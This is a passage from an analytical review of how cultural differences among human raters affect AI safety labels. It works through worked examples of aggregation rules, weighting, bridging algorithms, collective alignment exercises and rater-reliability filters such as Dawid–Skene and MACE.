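D_i is the rater's age, gender and, where available, ethnicity, and C_i is their cultural zone. For yes-or-no ratings, the researchers used a logistic version. They fitted the model with demographics alone, then added cultural zone and tested whether the fit improved more than chance would explain. They also calculated how much the variance of u_i fell, which shows how much of the difference in harshness between raters is due to their zones.

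| Dataset | What people rated | Raters | p-value for adding zone | Fall in variance between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 636 | 0.581 | none |
| CulturalFrames | AI-generated images | 379 | < 0.001 | 18.5% |
| PRISM | chatbot conversations | 1,303 | 0.012 | 1.1% |
| DICES-990 | chatbot conversations | 119 | 0.005 | 6.5% |
| NLPositionality | possible hate speech | 505 | 0.271 | 2.1% |
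| D3 | online comments | 4,309 | < 0.001 | 4.8% |
| CREHate | online posts | 1,039 | 0.008 | 1.1% |
| Severity (Jiang and colleagues) | kinds of harmful content | 1,416 | < 0.001 | 3.2% |

Cultural zone improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets, the exceptions being NLPositionality and DIVE. Nearly all the raters in NLPositionality came from one zone, so there was little effect to detect. In DIVE, zone improved the predictions only when it was added without the demographics, probably because the raters all lived in Britain or the United States and their ethnicity already gave much of the same information as their country of birth.

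The average fall in variance was 4.64 per cent, but only 2.7 per cent without CulturalFrames. CulturalFrames is weak evidence because raters from each culture judged their own set of images, and one culture's images may have contained more stereotypes. PRISM's raters also judged different material, since they rated their own conversations with a chatbot. The average was 3.9 per cent in the four datasets designed to have people from different countries judge the same items (D3, CREHate, DICES-990 and Severity).

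The results from these four datasets are also the most robust to changes in the analysis. Saakyan and colleagues repeated it with countries' scores on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, and again with four broad groups of countries. PRISM's result disappeared both times, while all four datasets still showed an effect of culture.

A fall of 4.64 per cent means that the typical effect of a rater's zone is about a fifth as large as the typical difference in harshness between raters. This effect is small, but the term β_C·C_i shifts a rater's answers by the same amount on every item, so the model can miss cases where raters from a zone are stricter on some subjects and more lenient on others. Researchers have to look at individual items to find such differences.

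### Items that only one group of countries finds unsafe

Saakyan and colleagues call an item culturally sensitive if most people in exactly one cultural quadrant would judge it unsafe. The quadrants come from dividing the Inglehart–Welzel map along its two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance and participation. A quadrant counts for an item only if at least three of its raters judged the item and those raters were not all of one gender or one age group (or, in some datasets, one ethnicity).

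For each quadrant q, the researchers estimate H_q, the probability that most people in the quadrant would call the item unsafe. The quadrant's score is

S_q = H_q × the product of (1 − H_r) over every other quadrant r

The score for quadrant q is the probability that q would call the item unsafe and all the others would call it safe, assuming the quadrants' judgements are independent. The method flags an item if any quadrant's score exceeds 0.5.

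For example, one comment in D3 calls something disgusting and asks how many more decades the Catholic Church will need "to wise up". All five raters from the traditional, self-expression quadrant judged it unsafe, while none of the eight from the secular, self-expression quadrant did. If every rate of unsafe votes is equally likely beforehand, the rate after k unsafe votes from n raters follows a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution. The probability that the rate is above one half is 1 − 0.5⁶, or 0.984, for 5 out of 5, and 0.5⁹, or 0.002, for 0 out of 8. The traditional quadrant's score is 0.984 multiplied by the probability that the secular quadrant's rate is not above one half, 0.998, which gives 0.98. Any other quadrant with enough raters could only lower this score.

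This near-certainty is about a fairly weak claim. Saakyan and colleagues usually counted every rating above the lowest on a graded scale as unsafe, to miss as little unsafe content as possible, so the five raters may have found the comment only slightly offensive.

Traditional countries are not always more sensitive. A CREHate post praising Uganda for "fighting back" against homosexuality received 11 unsafe votes out of 15 in the secular, self-expression quadrant and 1 out of 5 in the secular, survival quadrant, which gives a score of 0.86.

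Six datasets had items with valid ratings from more than one quadrant.

| Dataset | Valid items | Flagged items | Share flagged | Share with a threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 887 | 123 | 13.9% | 5.6% |
| DICES-990 | 990 | 130 | 13.1% | 7.5% |
| CREHate | 1,562 | 174 | 11.1% | 2.6% |
| NLPositionality | 9 | 1 | 11.1% | 0% |
| D3 | 4,453 | 485 | 10.9% | 3.4% |
| Severity | 66 | 2 | 3.0% | 1.5% |

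The share is roughly 10 per cent in most datasets, but the average falls to 3.4 per cent with the stricter threshold. The traditional, survival quadrant accounts for most of the flagged items in DIVE, DICES-990 and D3. In CREHate, more than half come from the secular, survival quadrant, which is probably Singapore.

Saakyan and colleagues' 10 per cent figure is a share of all valid items, including the many that everyone considers safe. They call it a false negative rate and write that a rater pool without enough cultures could miss about 10 per cent of unsafe items, but a false negative rate is the share of unsafe items that a process misses.

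The difference is large in DICES-990, whose raters lived in the United States and India. According to the paper's estimates, most American raters would call 127 of the 990 conversations unsafe, and most Indian raters would call 223 unsafe. The score marks 23 of the 127 as unsafe only to Americans, so at most 104 conversations would be called unsafe by most raters in both countries. Between 246 and 350 would therefore be called unsafe by most raters in at least one country, and the 130 flagged conversations are 37 to 53 per cent of these.

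Even this calculation assumes that an item is unsafe whenever most raters in one quadrant say so. A company that followed this rule everywhere would let the most easily offended quadrant decide each case. Saakyan and colleagues warn that this could lead to censorship or chatbots that refuse too much. The definition also leaves out items that two quadrants consider unsafe and two consider safe, so the flagged share does not measure all disagreement between cultures.

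### How much of the 10 per cent is chance

The method can flag items even when the quadrants have identical views. Suppose two quadrants each supply ten raters, and exactly half the people in each quadrant consider a comment unsafe. The method will flag the comment if at least six raters in one quadrant and at most four in the other call it unsafe, which happens 28 per cent of the time. The chance falls to 8 per cent if 30 per cent of people in each quadrant consider the comment unsafe, and to 1 per cent if 20 per cent do. False alarms are therefore most common for comments that divide people everywhere, and Davani and colleagues chose half of D3's comments because they were likely to do so.

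The obvious way to estimate how many items the method would flag by chance is to shuffle the quadrant labels among each item's raters many times and count the items it still flags. Saakyan and colleagues do not report this check. They vary the thresholds, which shows only how the share of flagged items depends on the cut-off.

The method's own probabilities are also a reason for caution. Most flagged items score between 0.5 and 0.7, and the average is about 0.68. If these probabilities are accurate, about a third of the flagged items are not ones that only this quadrant would call unsafe. The probabilities may be too high, because the method treats the quadrants as independent and, before anyone has voted, gives two quadrants a 50 per cent chance of disagreeing. A comment that is harmless in one part of the world is usually harmless in others, so a few split votes are weaker evidence of a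 cultural difference than the score implies. Only 0.07 per cent of D3's valid comments, about three, are very clear cases, with scores above 0.95.

Chance can't explain all the flagged items, though. If American and Indian raters had the same views, the method should flag about as many conversations for one country as for the other. In DICES-990, it flags 107 as unsafe only to the Indian raters and 23 as unsafe only to the Americans. DICES-990 also has about 52 raters per item, more than any other dataset except Severity, and the highest share of flagged items at the 0.7 threshold. So the evidence of cultural disagreement about particular items is fairly good for these two countries. For D3 and CREHate, 10 per cent is better treated as an upper estimate of the share of items that exactly one quadrant considers unsafe.

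### Disagreement among Arabic speakers

A quadrant's majority can hide sharp disagreement among people who share a language and often a religion. For *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) collected 29,214 judgements from native Arabic speakers in Egypt, Sudan, Syria, Qatar and Algeria. The raters read answers from six AI models to 1,623 Arabic prompts on subjects such as religion, family and politics. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how culturally appropriate it was for an Arabic-speaking audience, and had to explain every score in writing. Three people, usually from different countries, judged each answer.

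Agreement was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Two raters' scores were within one point of each other on a five-point scale 74.1 per cent of the time.

The researchers then examined the 50 answers with the widest spread of scores. Each had received both a 1 and a 5, and in almost all cases both raters gave a coherent reason. They usually disagreed about whether a good answer should take an explicit Arab-Islamic position or present several views even-handedly. Raters agreed least on gender and politics.

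With three scores from 1 to 5, any set that includes both a 1 and a 5 has a wider spread than any set that does not. The finding that all 50 contain both extremes therefore shows only that at least 50 of the 9,738 answers did, and there may have been many more. The written reasons are better evidence, because they make it unlikely that most of these splits came from careless clicking.

Altinisik and colleagues chose topics on which they expected Arab and Western views to contrast sharply, and asked about widely shared norms, not personal opinions. The Arab raters still disagreed about what those norms require. Some of this disagreement may be between countries, since an Egyptian and a Qatari may have different norms in mind, but the study does not separate it from disagreement within each country.

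On the Inglehart–Welzel map, these countries would probably all fall in the traditional, survival quadrant. If two of an answer's three raters called it inappropriate and the third gave it a 5, the quadrant's majority rating would be "inappropriate", and a comparison of quadrants would not show the third rater's view.

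## Recruiting, weighting and combining the groups

When a crowd has too few people from some cultures, its organisers can recruit more of them, give their answers extra weight or change how answers are combined into a verdict. All three require knowing which cultures are underrepresented, and hate speech researchers often lack that information.

*From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveys 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages. For English, Arabic and Spanish, it uses location data to work out where the people who posted the tweets lived. The English tweets came mainly from users in the United States and Britain, the Arabic tweets from users in Jordan, and the Spanish tweets from users in Chile and Spain. India, Nigeria and Pakistan had a smaller share of the English tweets than of the world's English speakers. Twitter's user base is part of the cause,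 since countries' shares of the English data correlated at 0.99 with their shares of Twitter's English-language users. Jordan's share comes largely from one very big dataset whose creators deliberately chose users there.

These figures concern the people who wrote the posts. Researchers know less about the raters, because none of the English datasets that Tonneau and colleagues checked reported the origin of both its posts and its raters. In one project, 48 per cent of the crowd workers who labelled English tweets were from Venezuela. Raters may not recognise what makes a post from another country hateful, as with the joke about Harlem in CREHate.

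### Quotas and weights

A quota is a target number of people to recruit from each group. Recruiters accept volunteers from a group until its quota is full. They need to know how large each group is in the target population and have a way to reach its members. A quota controls how many people come from a group, but not which members are recruited.

Separate quotas for country and age can still leave one country with nearly all young raters, so recruiters need quotas for combinations of these traits. Crossing 20 countries with two genders and four age groups makes 160 combinations, but the average comment in the D3 dataset had about 30 raters, according to Saakyan and colleagues.

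Even a well-funded survey may not fill its quotas. The AI company Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans about AI for its Public Record series. The polling firm YouGov set quotas for age, gender, education and ethnicity within every state. It aimed for about 1,000 people in most states but recruited only 232 in Alaska.

Weighting corrects the balance between groups after the answers are collected. Each person's weight is their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose the panel of judges from cultures A and B is meant to represent a population that is half A and half B. Each of the 80 judges from A then counts as 0.625 of a vote (50 ÷ 80), and each of the 20 from B as 2.5 votes (50 ÷ 20). The judges who call the act wrong now cast 12.5 votes from A and 45 from B, or 57.5 per cent of the total, so the verdict changes to "wrong".

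If the judges are random samples of their cultures, this figure has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the organisers can't quite rule out an even split. With 50 judges from each culture, the margin would have been about 7 points. Weighting can widen the margin by much more than this. Anthropic reports a margin of 9.1 points for Wyoming, the same as for a simple random sample of about 116 people, although every state had at least 232 respondents.

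Weighting is unreliable when a group has very few members in the sample. If the panel had 97 judges from A and three from B, each judge from B would count as 16.7 votes. If 25 per cent of A still called the act wrong, the weighted share for "wrong" would be 62.5 per cent if all three judges from B agreed, but 45.8 per cent if one of them did not, so a single person could change the majority verdict. Even if 90 per cent of B considers the act wrong, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one of three randomly chosen members will not.

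A larger sample doesn't help if the members of a group who can be reached online are not typical of it. Suppose a fifth of B is online and 90 per cent of them call the act wrong, compared with 30 per cent of everyone else in B. The true figure is 42 per cent for B and 33.5 per cent for a population that is half A and half B. An online survey would give 57.5 per cent for that population however many people it recruited. Organisers can correct this only if the difference is due to something they have measured. If B's online members differ just because they are young, giving older judges more weight will work, but it won't if older people online think like younger people online. Anthropic's survey has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it reached only internet users but weighted them to match all American residents aged 16 and over.

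### Estimating small groups from similar people

Multilevel regression with poststratification can estimate opinion in groups that are too small to weight safely. It has two stages, which *Visualising Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2022) sets out. Analysts divide the population into cells, such as women in their thirties with a degree who live in a particular region, and fit a multilevel model that predicts the average answer in every cell. They then average the predictions, counting each cell in proportion to its real size:

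population estimate = Σ Nⱼθⱼ / Σ Nⱼ

Nⱼ is the number of people in cell j of the population, and θⱼ is the predicted answer for that cell. The survey supplies the predictions, but the cell sizes have to come from a census or a similar source. *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019) applies the method to an American telephone survey, crossing age, sex, ethnicity, education, state and income to make 2,577,744 possible cells. It takes their sizes from a government survey that Americans are legally required to answer. A crowd from 50 countries would need a comparable table for each country, and a census can't supply the number of people in a culture it doesn't ask about.

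The model pulls the estimates for small groups towards the average. In a simple version, a group's own answers get a weight of n / (n + k), where n is the number of raters from the group and k is the variance within groups divided by the variance between them. If countries account for 6 per cent of the variance, as in the survey on AI and jobs, k is about 16. Twenty raters' answers then get a weight of 56 per cent, and three raters' answers get 16 per cent. If all three raters from B call an act wrong and the average across cultures is 40 per cent, the model estimates that about 50 per cent of people in B would call it wrong.

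This is a sensible guess when most cultures differ little, and it will usually be closer to the truth than the raw figure of 100 per cent. But the method partly bases its estimate for a barely sampled culture on other cultures' opinions, so the error is larger for more unusual cultures. Like ordinary weighting, the method also assumes that the people who answered resemble those in the same cell who did not.

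### Four rules for cultures A and B

Even with perfect samples of both cultures, the organisers would still have to choose a rule for combining them.

| Rule | Verdict | A's deviation rate | B's deviation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per judge | "acceptable" | 25% | 90% |
| Equal weight per culture | "wrong" | 75% | 10% |
| Any culture's majority can object | "wrong" | 75% | 10% |
| Separate verdicts | "acceptable" for A, "wrong" for B | 25% | 10% |

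The rates in the table compare each culture with the verdict that applies to it. When there are only two answers, if 25 per cent of a group disagree with one, 75 per cent disagree with the other. Changing the verdict therefore moves the higher rate from one culture to the other and leaves the gap at 65 points. A single verdict could bring both rates to zero only if every judge in both cultures agreed.

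One vote per judge leaves fewer people in disagreement with the verdict than equal weight per culture does (38 compared with 62). Equal weight per culture gives a lower average of the two cultures' disagreement rates (42.5 per cent compared with 57.5) and a lower rate for the culture that disagrees more (75 per cent compared with 90).

Equal weighting is very sensitive to how the organisers count cultures. If they divided A into two cultures of 40 judges with the same views, B would have a third of the weight instead of half. The share for "wrong" would fall to 46.7 per cent and the verdict would change back, because "wrong" wins only if B has more than 38.5 per cent of the weight.

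Splitting A makes no difference if one culture's objection is decisive, but this rule becomes stricter as the number of cultures grows. If 20 cultures each had an independent 10 per cent chance of objecting to a harmless text, at least one would object 88 per cent of the time. The outcome also depends on what counts as an objection. If the question were whether to ban the act and any culture could veto the ban, A would win.

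Separate verdicts are the only option that gives both cultures their lower rate, and they show what each majority thinks. They suit a website that can apply different rules in different countries. They are less useful when the same text reaches readers in both cultures, because someone still has to decide which verdict applies. They also leave out the views of the 20 judges in A and the two in B who disagree with their own majority.

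### Rewarding agreement across groups

Bridging rules select statements that opposing groups both accept, and leave disputed questions unsettled. Perhaps the simplest rule ranks each statement by its approval rate in the group that likes it least, as *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) explains.

Polis, an online platform for public consultation, multiplies the groups' approval rates instead. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements, and the software sorts them into opinion groups according to their votes. Its measure of group-informed consensus, as given by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, is

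consensus on statement s = the product over all groups g of P(agree | g, s)

P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group g agrees with statement s. If the opinion groups matched cultures A and B, "the act is wrong" would score 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225, and "the act is acceptable" would score 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.075.

Huang and colleagues used Polis to let Americans propose principles for an AI model, and kept statements that scored at least 0.723. Neither statement about the act would come close. With two groups, a statement needs at least 72.3 per cent approval in each to reach this cut-off, since the other group's rate can't exceed 100 per cent. A small group can therefore block a statement it dislikes, but it can't secure a place for one that only its own members support. The statements that failed for lack of agreement between the groups included two familiar political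 positions, one putting the common good before individual rights and the other putting individual liberty before collective welfare.

Polis also protects only the groups that its software finds, and it found two among Huang and colleagues' participants. A culture that made up 5 per cent of the participants would probably have been absorbed into one of those groups and been unable to block anything.

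Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to misleading posts, adopted a bridging rule in March 2022. Until then it had used majority rule, as Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, describe. The new algorithm treats a rating roughly as

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's slant)

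The last term accounts for approval that comes mainly from one side, and X uses the helpfulness term to decide whether to publish a note. If raters who usually disagree do not reach a consensus, the note stays unpublished, as *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) explains. According to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), this happens to a significant number of valid notes. *Community Notes* (2025) warns that bridging may neglect verifiable but contentious claims. The rule can therefore leave out a minority that is right about the facts as well as one with unusual values.

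The algorithm also places all raters on a single line, so it can't represent a religious or linguistic minority as a separate side if the group's disagreements don't follow that line. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) tested whether the algorithm discards a second line of disagreement. Some notes scored equally low with one line or two, so the single line did not cause their low scores, and some of them may have been less helpful.

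### Reserving places for minorities

Niche statements may express minority views or new ideas, and *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) notes that a democratic process arguably has to include them. Proportional rules from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, do this by guaranteeing representation to large enough groups. One such guarantee, justified representation, applies when n people choose a list of k statements. If a group of at least n/k people all approve of the same statement, at least one member of that group must approve of something on the final list.

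If the 100 judges choose six statements, the threshold is 16.7 people, so the 18 judges from B who call the act wrong qualify. If they choose five, the threshold is 20 and the group is two short. Dissenters from A could bring the group up to 20, but then a statement that only one of those dissenters likes would satisfy the guarantee. Stronger versions guarantee large groups more places. No version helps much with a single verdict, because the threshold is then all 100 judges.

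Proportional rules leave out positions with too few supporters, and those of people who dissent in such different ways that no statement unites them. The rules can also put contradictory statements on the same list. A proportional version of Huang and colleagues' project might have included both the principle about the common good and the one about individual liberty, and the developers would have had to decide what the model should do when the two conflict.

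### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (2022) asks developers to state whose judgements their software should follow. Gordon and colleagues trained a model on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280, to predict how each of these people would rate a new comment. A developer then specifies a jury of 12, for example six women and six men. The system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts their members' ratings and reports the median jury's verdict.

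A standard model that made the same prediction for every rater was off by an average of 0.90 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding the raters' group memberships reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their individual rating histories reduced it to 0.61. The improvement was greatest for Black raters, whose error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. The error for Asian raters fell from 0.83 to 0.62, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.29 to 0.03. Most of the improvement came from the individual histories, which fits the finding that raters vary much more within groups than between them.

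Sixteen online moderators then designed juries, which on average had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the pool that trained the standard model. The juries reversed an average of 13.6 per cent of the standard model's verdicts of "toxic" or "not toxic". Pairs of raters disagreed about the comments with reversed verdicts 46.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.2 per cent for the others.

Part of this measured effect on verdicts may be unrelated to who was on the juries. The comparison changed both the mix of judges and the method of prediction, and a more accurate model would have changed some verdicts even with the original mix. The jurors' votes were also predictions, and the system can't include a group that is missing from the data. Gordon and colleagues had to drop about 4 per cent of the requested juror descriptions because too few raters matched them.

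Stating who is on the jury makes the choice of judges visible, but that choice affects the result just as much. If a jury of 12 were drawn from cultures A and B, the expected share of jurors answering "wrong" would be 46.7 per cent with four jurors from B and 52.1 per cent, a majority, with five.

### Giving people an answer they can choose

Recruiting a balanced crowd achieves little if the answers some people prefer aren't among the options. AI developers often show people several replies from a language model and ask which is best. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on faith, but if the model writes only secular replies, the data can't show that preference.

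The researchers surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and offered them replies written to express opposite ends of the two value axes on the Inglehart–Welzel map. In every country, a substantial share of people had preferences in each of the four quadrants, so setting quotas by country alone would not ensure a balance of values. But the English replies of 21 language models were almost all secular and self-expressive. By the researchers' measure, the models covered 41 per cent of people's preferences, meaning that 41 per cent of people had preferences at least as secular and self-expressive as the models' lowest scores. The figure does not measure how often people would have chosen the models' replies.

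When a model wrote four replies independently, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included a reply expressing traditional values, and 30 per cent included one expressing survival values. Asking it to write four replies that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60 and 53 per cent. The team then trained models to favour each kind of value. Training on the independently written replies made little difference, but models fine-tuned on the more varied ones beat the originals in roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons.

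In that experiment, another AI model chose the preferred replies and also judged the results. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn a preference more easily from varied options, but not that any cultural group liked the trained models better.

Zhang and colleagues used the same technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the dataset records each person's choices separately, so disagreement remains visible. Whether a model trained on the data reflects that disagreement will depend on how the developers combine the choices.

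### Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI

Huang and colleagues, at Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, measured how public input affected a model. They recruited 1,002 American adults, who cast 38,252 votes on statements, and wrote 75 principles from the statements that passed the cut-off. They then trained two models that differed only in their principles. One used the public's list, and the other used the list behind Anthropic's Claude models at the time.

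The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including nationality, religion and disability, and did equally well on language and mathematics. But its answers to opinion polls were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers attribute this to the model declining to give an opinion more often, probably because the public's principles, which both opinion groups had accepted, stressed impartiality.

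The exercise also did less for people outside the United States. Anthropic's list has four principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised backgrounds, while the public's list has none, although the organisers had included respect for non-Western perspectives among their 21 opening statements. The public's list does include acceptance of people of different races and religions.

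OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. They ranked four possible replies to each prompt, and a model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time, but agreement could have been much lower in some countries.

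OpenAI adopted some changes to the Model Spec based on preferences that participants had in common, and left their disagreements for future research. It did not ask participants whether the proposed changes reflected what they had meant. The consultation did change the document, but the study did not measure how those changes affected the models' replies.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026), a follow-up, examined the reasons behind the participants' preferences. The researchers released about 15,000 criteria, which participants had rated or written, for judging replies to 986 prompts. The full version keeps conflicting criteria. The core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and the researchers acknowledge that it often reflects "the biases of dominant perspectives". For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal,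 the full version includes a request to explain the Islamic context. The core version drops this but keeps a request to mention gender equality.

Hitzig and colleagues tested both versions on new replies with 982 people, 297 of whom were new to the project. The full version matched the crowd's average ranking on 75 per cent of comparisons and the core version on 76 per cent. They conclude that the core version preserves most of the useful information. But comparing against the average ranking is a poor way to detect the loss of a minority's criteria, because those criteria have little effect on the average. To detect such a loss, they would need to report accuracy separately for each cultural group.

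In March 2026, OpenAI said it was still investing in collective alignment. Anthropic's Public Record, published in June, had about 50 times as many participants as either company's earlier exercise. It found, for example, that 71 per cent of Americans want the government involved in developing and regulating AI. But it covers only the United States, and Anthropic reports no change to any model as a result.

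## Removing unreliable raters and its cost to dissenters

Balancing a crowd achieves little if some of its members click without reading. Researchers call these people spammers, and they made up 15 and 19 per cent of the raters in the two datasets that *Balancing Quality and Variation* examines. Organisers often look for spammers by comparing each person's answers with everyone else's, then drop the spammers' answers or give them less weight. This comparison can fail to distinguish someone who sincerely disagrees with most of the crowd from someone who isn't paying attention.

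### How Dawid–Skene estimates reliability

The algorithm behind many of these methods comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes in patients' records when nobody knows the true answers. Anyone who knew the true answers could count each observer's mistakes, and anyone who knew the error rates could weigh the observers' answers and work out the truth. The algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between these two calculations:

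1. Guess the true label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and estimate each rater's error rates.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to raters with fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

*DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips, applies these steps to the more subjective question of how bored, confused, engaged or frustrated the people in the clips are.

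Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Voter Attribute Bias for Fair Opinion Aggregation*, give a formula for step 3 that amounts to

probability that the true label is k ∝ ρₖ × the product over all raters i of πᵢ(x | k)

Here ρₖ is the share of items whose true label is k, and πᵢ(x | k) is how often rater i answers x on those items. Multiplying the terms assumes that raters make mistakes independently.

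The Dawid–Skene method works well when each item has a right answer. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tests it on simulated labels with known true values. With five expert and seven mediocre annotators and three labels per item, majority voting recovered 85.4 per cent of the true labels and Dawid–Skene 88.7 per cent. In another simulation, where two of the twelve annotators were adversarial and error rates depended on an item's true category, Dawid–Skene outperformed majority voting by 8.7 to 10.8 percentage points.

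### Two dissenters and ten texts

Suppose three judges from culture A and two from culture B label ten texts as offensive or fine.

| Texts | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | offensive | offensive | offensive | offensive | offensive | offensive |
| 4 | fine | fine | fine | fine | fine | fine |
| 5 | fine | fine | offensive | fine | fine | fine |
| 6–9 | fine | fine | fine | offensive | offensive | fine |
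| 10 | fine | fine | offensive | offensive | offensive | offensive |

B1 and B2 agree with each other on every text. A3 is a little careless and clicked the wrong button on text 5.

The majority labels make four texts offensive (1–3 and 10) and six fine. Against these labels, A1 and A2 each miss one of the four offensive texts. A3 wrongly calls one of the six fine texts offensive, while B1 and B2 wrongly call four of the six offensive. For text 10, step 3 therefore gives

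offensive: 0.4 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.025

fine: 0.6 × 1 × 1 × 1/6 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.044

The probability that text 10 is offensive is 0.025 ÷ (0.025 + 0.044), or 36 per cent, although three of the five judges called it offensive. A second round starts from this figure, so A1 and A2 look more accurate and the others less so.

The table shows each judge's quality score, which *CROWDLAB* (2022) defines as the probability of answering correctly, averaged over the possible true labels.

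| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A1 and A2 | 88% | 95% | 100% |
| Score of A3 | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| Score of B1 and B2 | 67% | 65% | 64% |
| Probability that text 10 is offensive | 36% | 5% | 0% |

Under majority voting, all five votes would have counted equally. In round 1, an "offensive" vote from the careless A3 multiplies the odds that a text is offensive by 6, while one from B1 or B2 multiplies them by only 1.5. By the end, the figures are 3.5 and 1.4. The procedure has overruled the judges from B on the one disputed text where they were in the majority, and A3's score has fallen partly because A3 voted with them. If the panel had contained three judges like B1 and two like A1, the same procedure would have marked down the judges from A.

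The algorithm also hides how divided the crowd was. Two of the five judges called texts 6–9 offensive, but after one round the estimated probability that these texts are offensive is zero. Ueda and colleagues give a similar example with ten voters who are each right 90 per cent of the time. If they split six to four, Dawid–Skene puts the probability of the more popular answer at 98.8 per cent. In a simulation with 1,000 voters whose opinions were often close to evenly split, the algorithm's estimates of the split were off by 41 percentage points on average, compared with 2 points for a simple count. Rounding every split to 0 or 100 per cent would produce about the same error as the algorithm.

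### MACE and CrowdTruth

Dawid–Skene allows a rater to make different mistakes on different kinds of item. MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) models error more simply. It assumes that on each item a rater either gives the true answer or spams, and that a spammed answer depends only on the rater's habits. A rater's competence is the probability of not spamming.

MACE therefore models every wrong answer as spam. Suppose it gave the ten texts the same final labels as Dawid–Skene. Without the prior assumptions MACE normally adds, its best-fitting description of B1 would be a rater who answers honestly two times in seven and otherwise clicks "offensive" regardless of the text.

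CrowdTruth scores each rater by multiplying two measures of how similar their answers are to other people's, rather than by estimating probabilities. One measure compares the rater with other individual raters, and the other with those raters' combined answers. Both give less weight to ambiguous items, and the first also gives more weight to high-scoring raters. The scores depend on one another, so the software recalculates them until they settle.

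The allowance for ambiguity would help B1 and B2, whose disagreements with A1 and A2 are all on texts that split the panel three to two. But a rater's score still depends on agreeing with other raters. Before any weighting, B1's answers match another rater's 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for A3 and 70 per cent for A1. None of the three methods can represent a second answer that a group shares, so members of that group get lower scores each time the group disagrees with the majority.

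### Filtering two real crowds

*Balancing Quality and Variation* tested the effect of using such scores to remove people from two datasets. The first, DICES-350, contains judgements by 123 raters on whether 350 items were harmful. The other is a survey in which 207 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 questions about their experience of crowd work on a seven-point scale. The datasets' organisers had identified 19 spammers in DICES-350 and 40 in the survey.

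The researchers ranked the raters by MACE competence, by CrowdTruth score, by average chance-corrected agreement with each of the other raters, and at random. They then removed increasing numbers of the lowest-ranked raters and counted how many raters each method had correctly classified as spammers or genuine.

Most people are genuine, so removing nobody classifies 85 per cent of the DICES-350 raters and 81 per cent of the survey respondents correctly. A filter improves on this only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers. In the survey, at least half of the people removed were genuine at every cut-off, whichever method was used. In DICES-350, MACE and average agreement improved on removing nobody when they removed fewer than 10 per cent of raters, and they did best at 2 to 4 per cent. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody.

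All three methods generally reduced entropy, a measure of how varied the answers are, while random removal did not. CrowdTruth reduced it most. Entropy could also fall because a method had correctly removed spammers who answered at random, so the researchers compared the average answer to each item after filtering with the average among genuine raters. In the survey, the difference hardly changed while a method removed fewer than 5 per cent of people, then grew. In DICES-350, it grew much faster with CrowdTruth than with the other methods.

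The researchers conclude that removing fewer than 5 per cent of raters is safest. This limits the harm that filters do, but it would leave at least 13 of the 19 spammers in DICES-350 and 30 of the 40 in the survey.

The filters perform badly partly because they target unusually random answers. Most spammers gave answers as varied as those of genuine raters, and the ones who stood out were less random, often giving nearly the same answer every time. In tests with artificial spammers, all three methods could find those who clicked at random, but only MACE found those who always chose the dataset's most common answer, and only in DICES-350. In the survey, most questions had the same most common answer, so a person who always gave it looked highly competent. A filter based on agreement can therefore remove raters who read the questions and disagree, while keeping some who never read them.

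These results come from only two datasets because the rest of the 22 the researchers considered lacked usable records of enough spammers. Some organisers had lost the spammers' answers, and others had never recorded who the spammers were. The labels are also uncertain because the organisers inferred them from people's answers, attention checks and other information, and may have counted some honest dissenters as spammers.

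### Which groups lose

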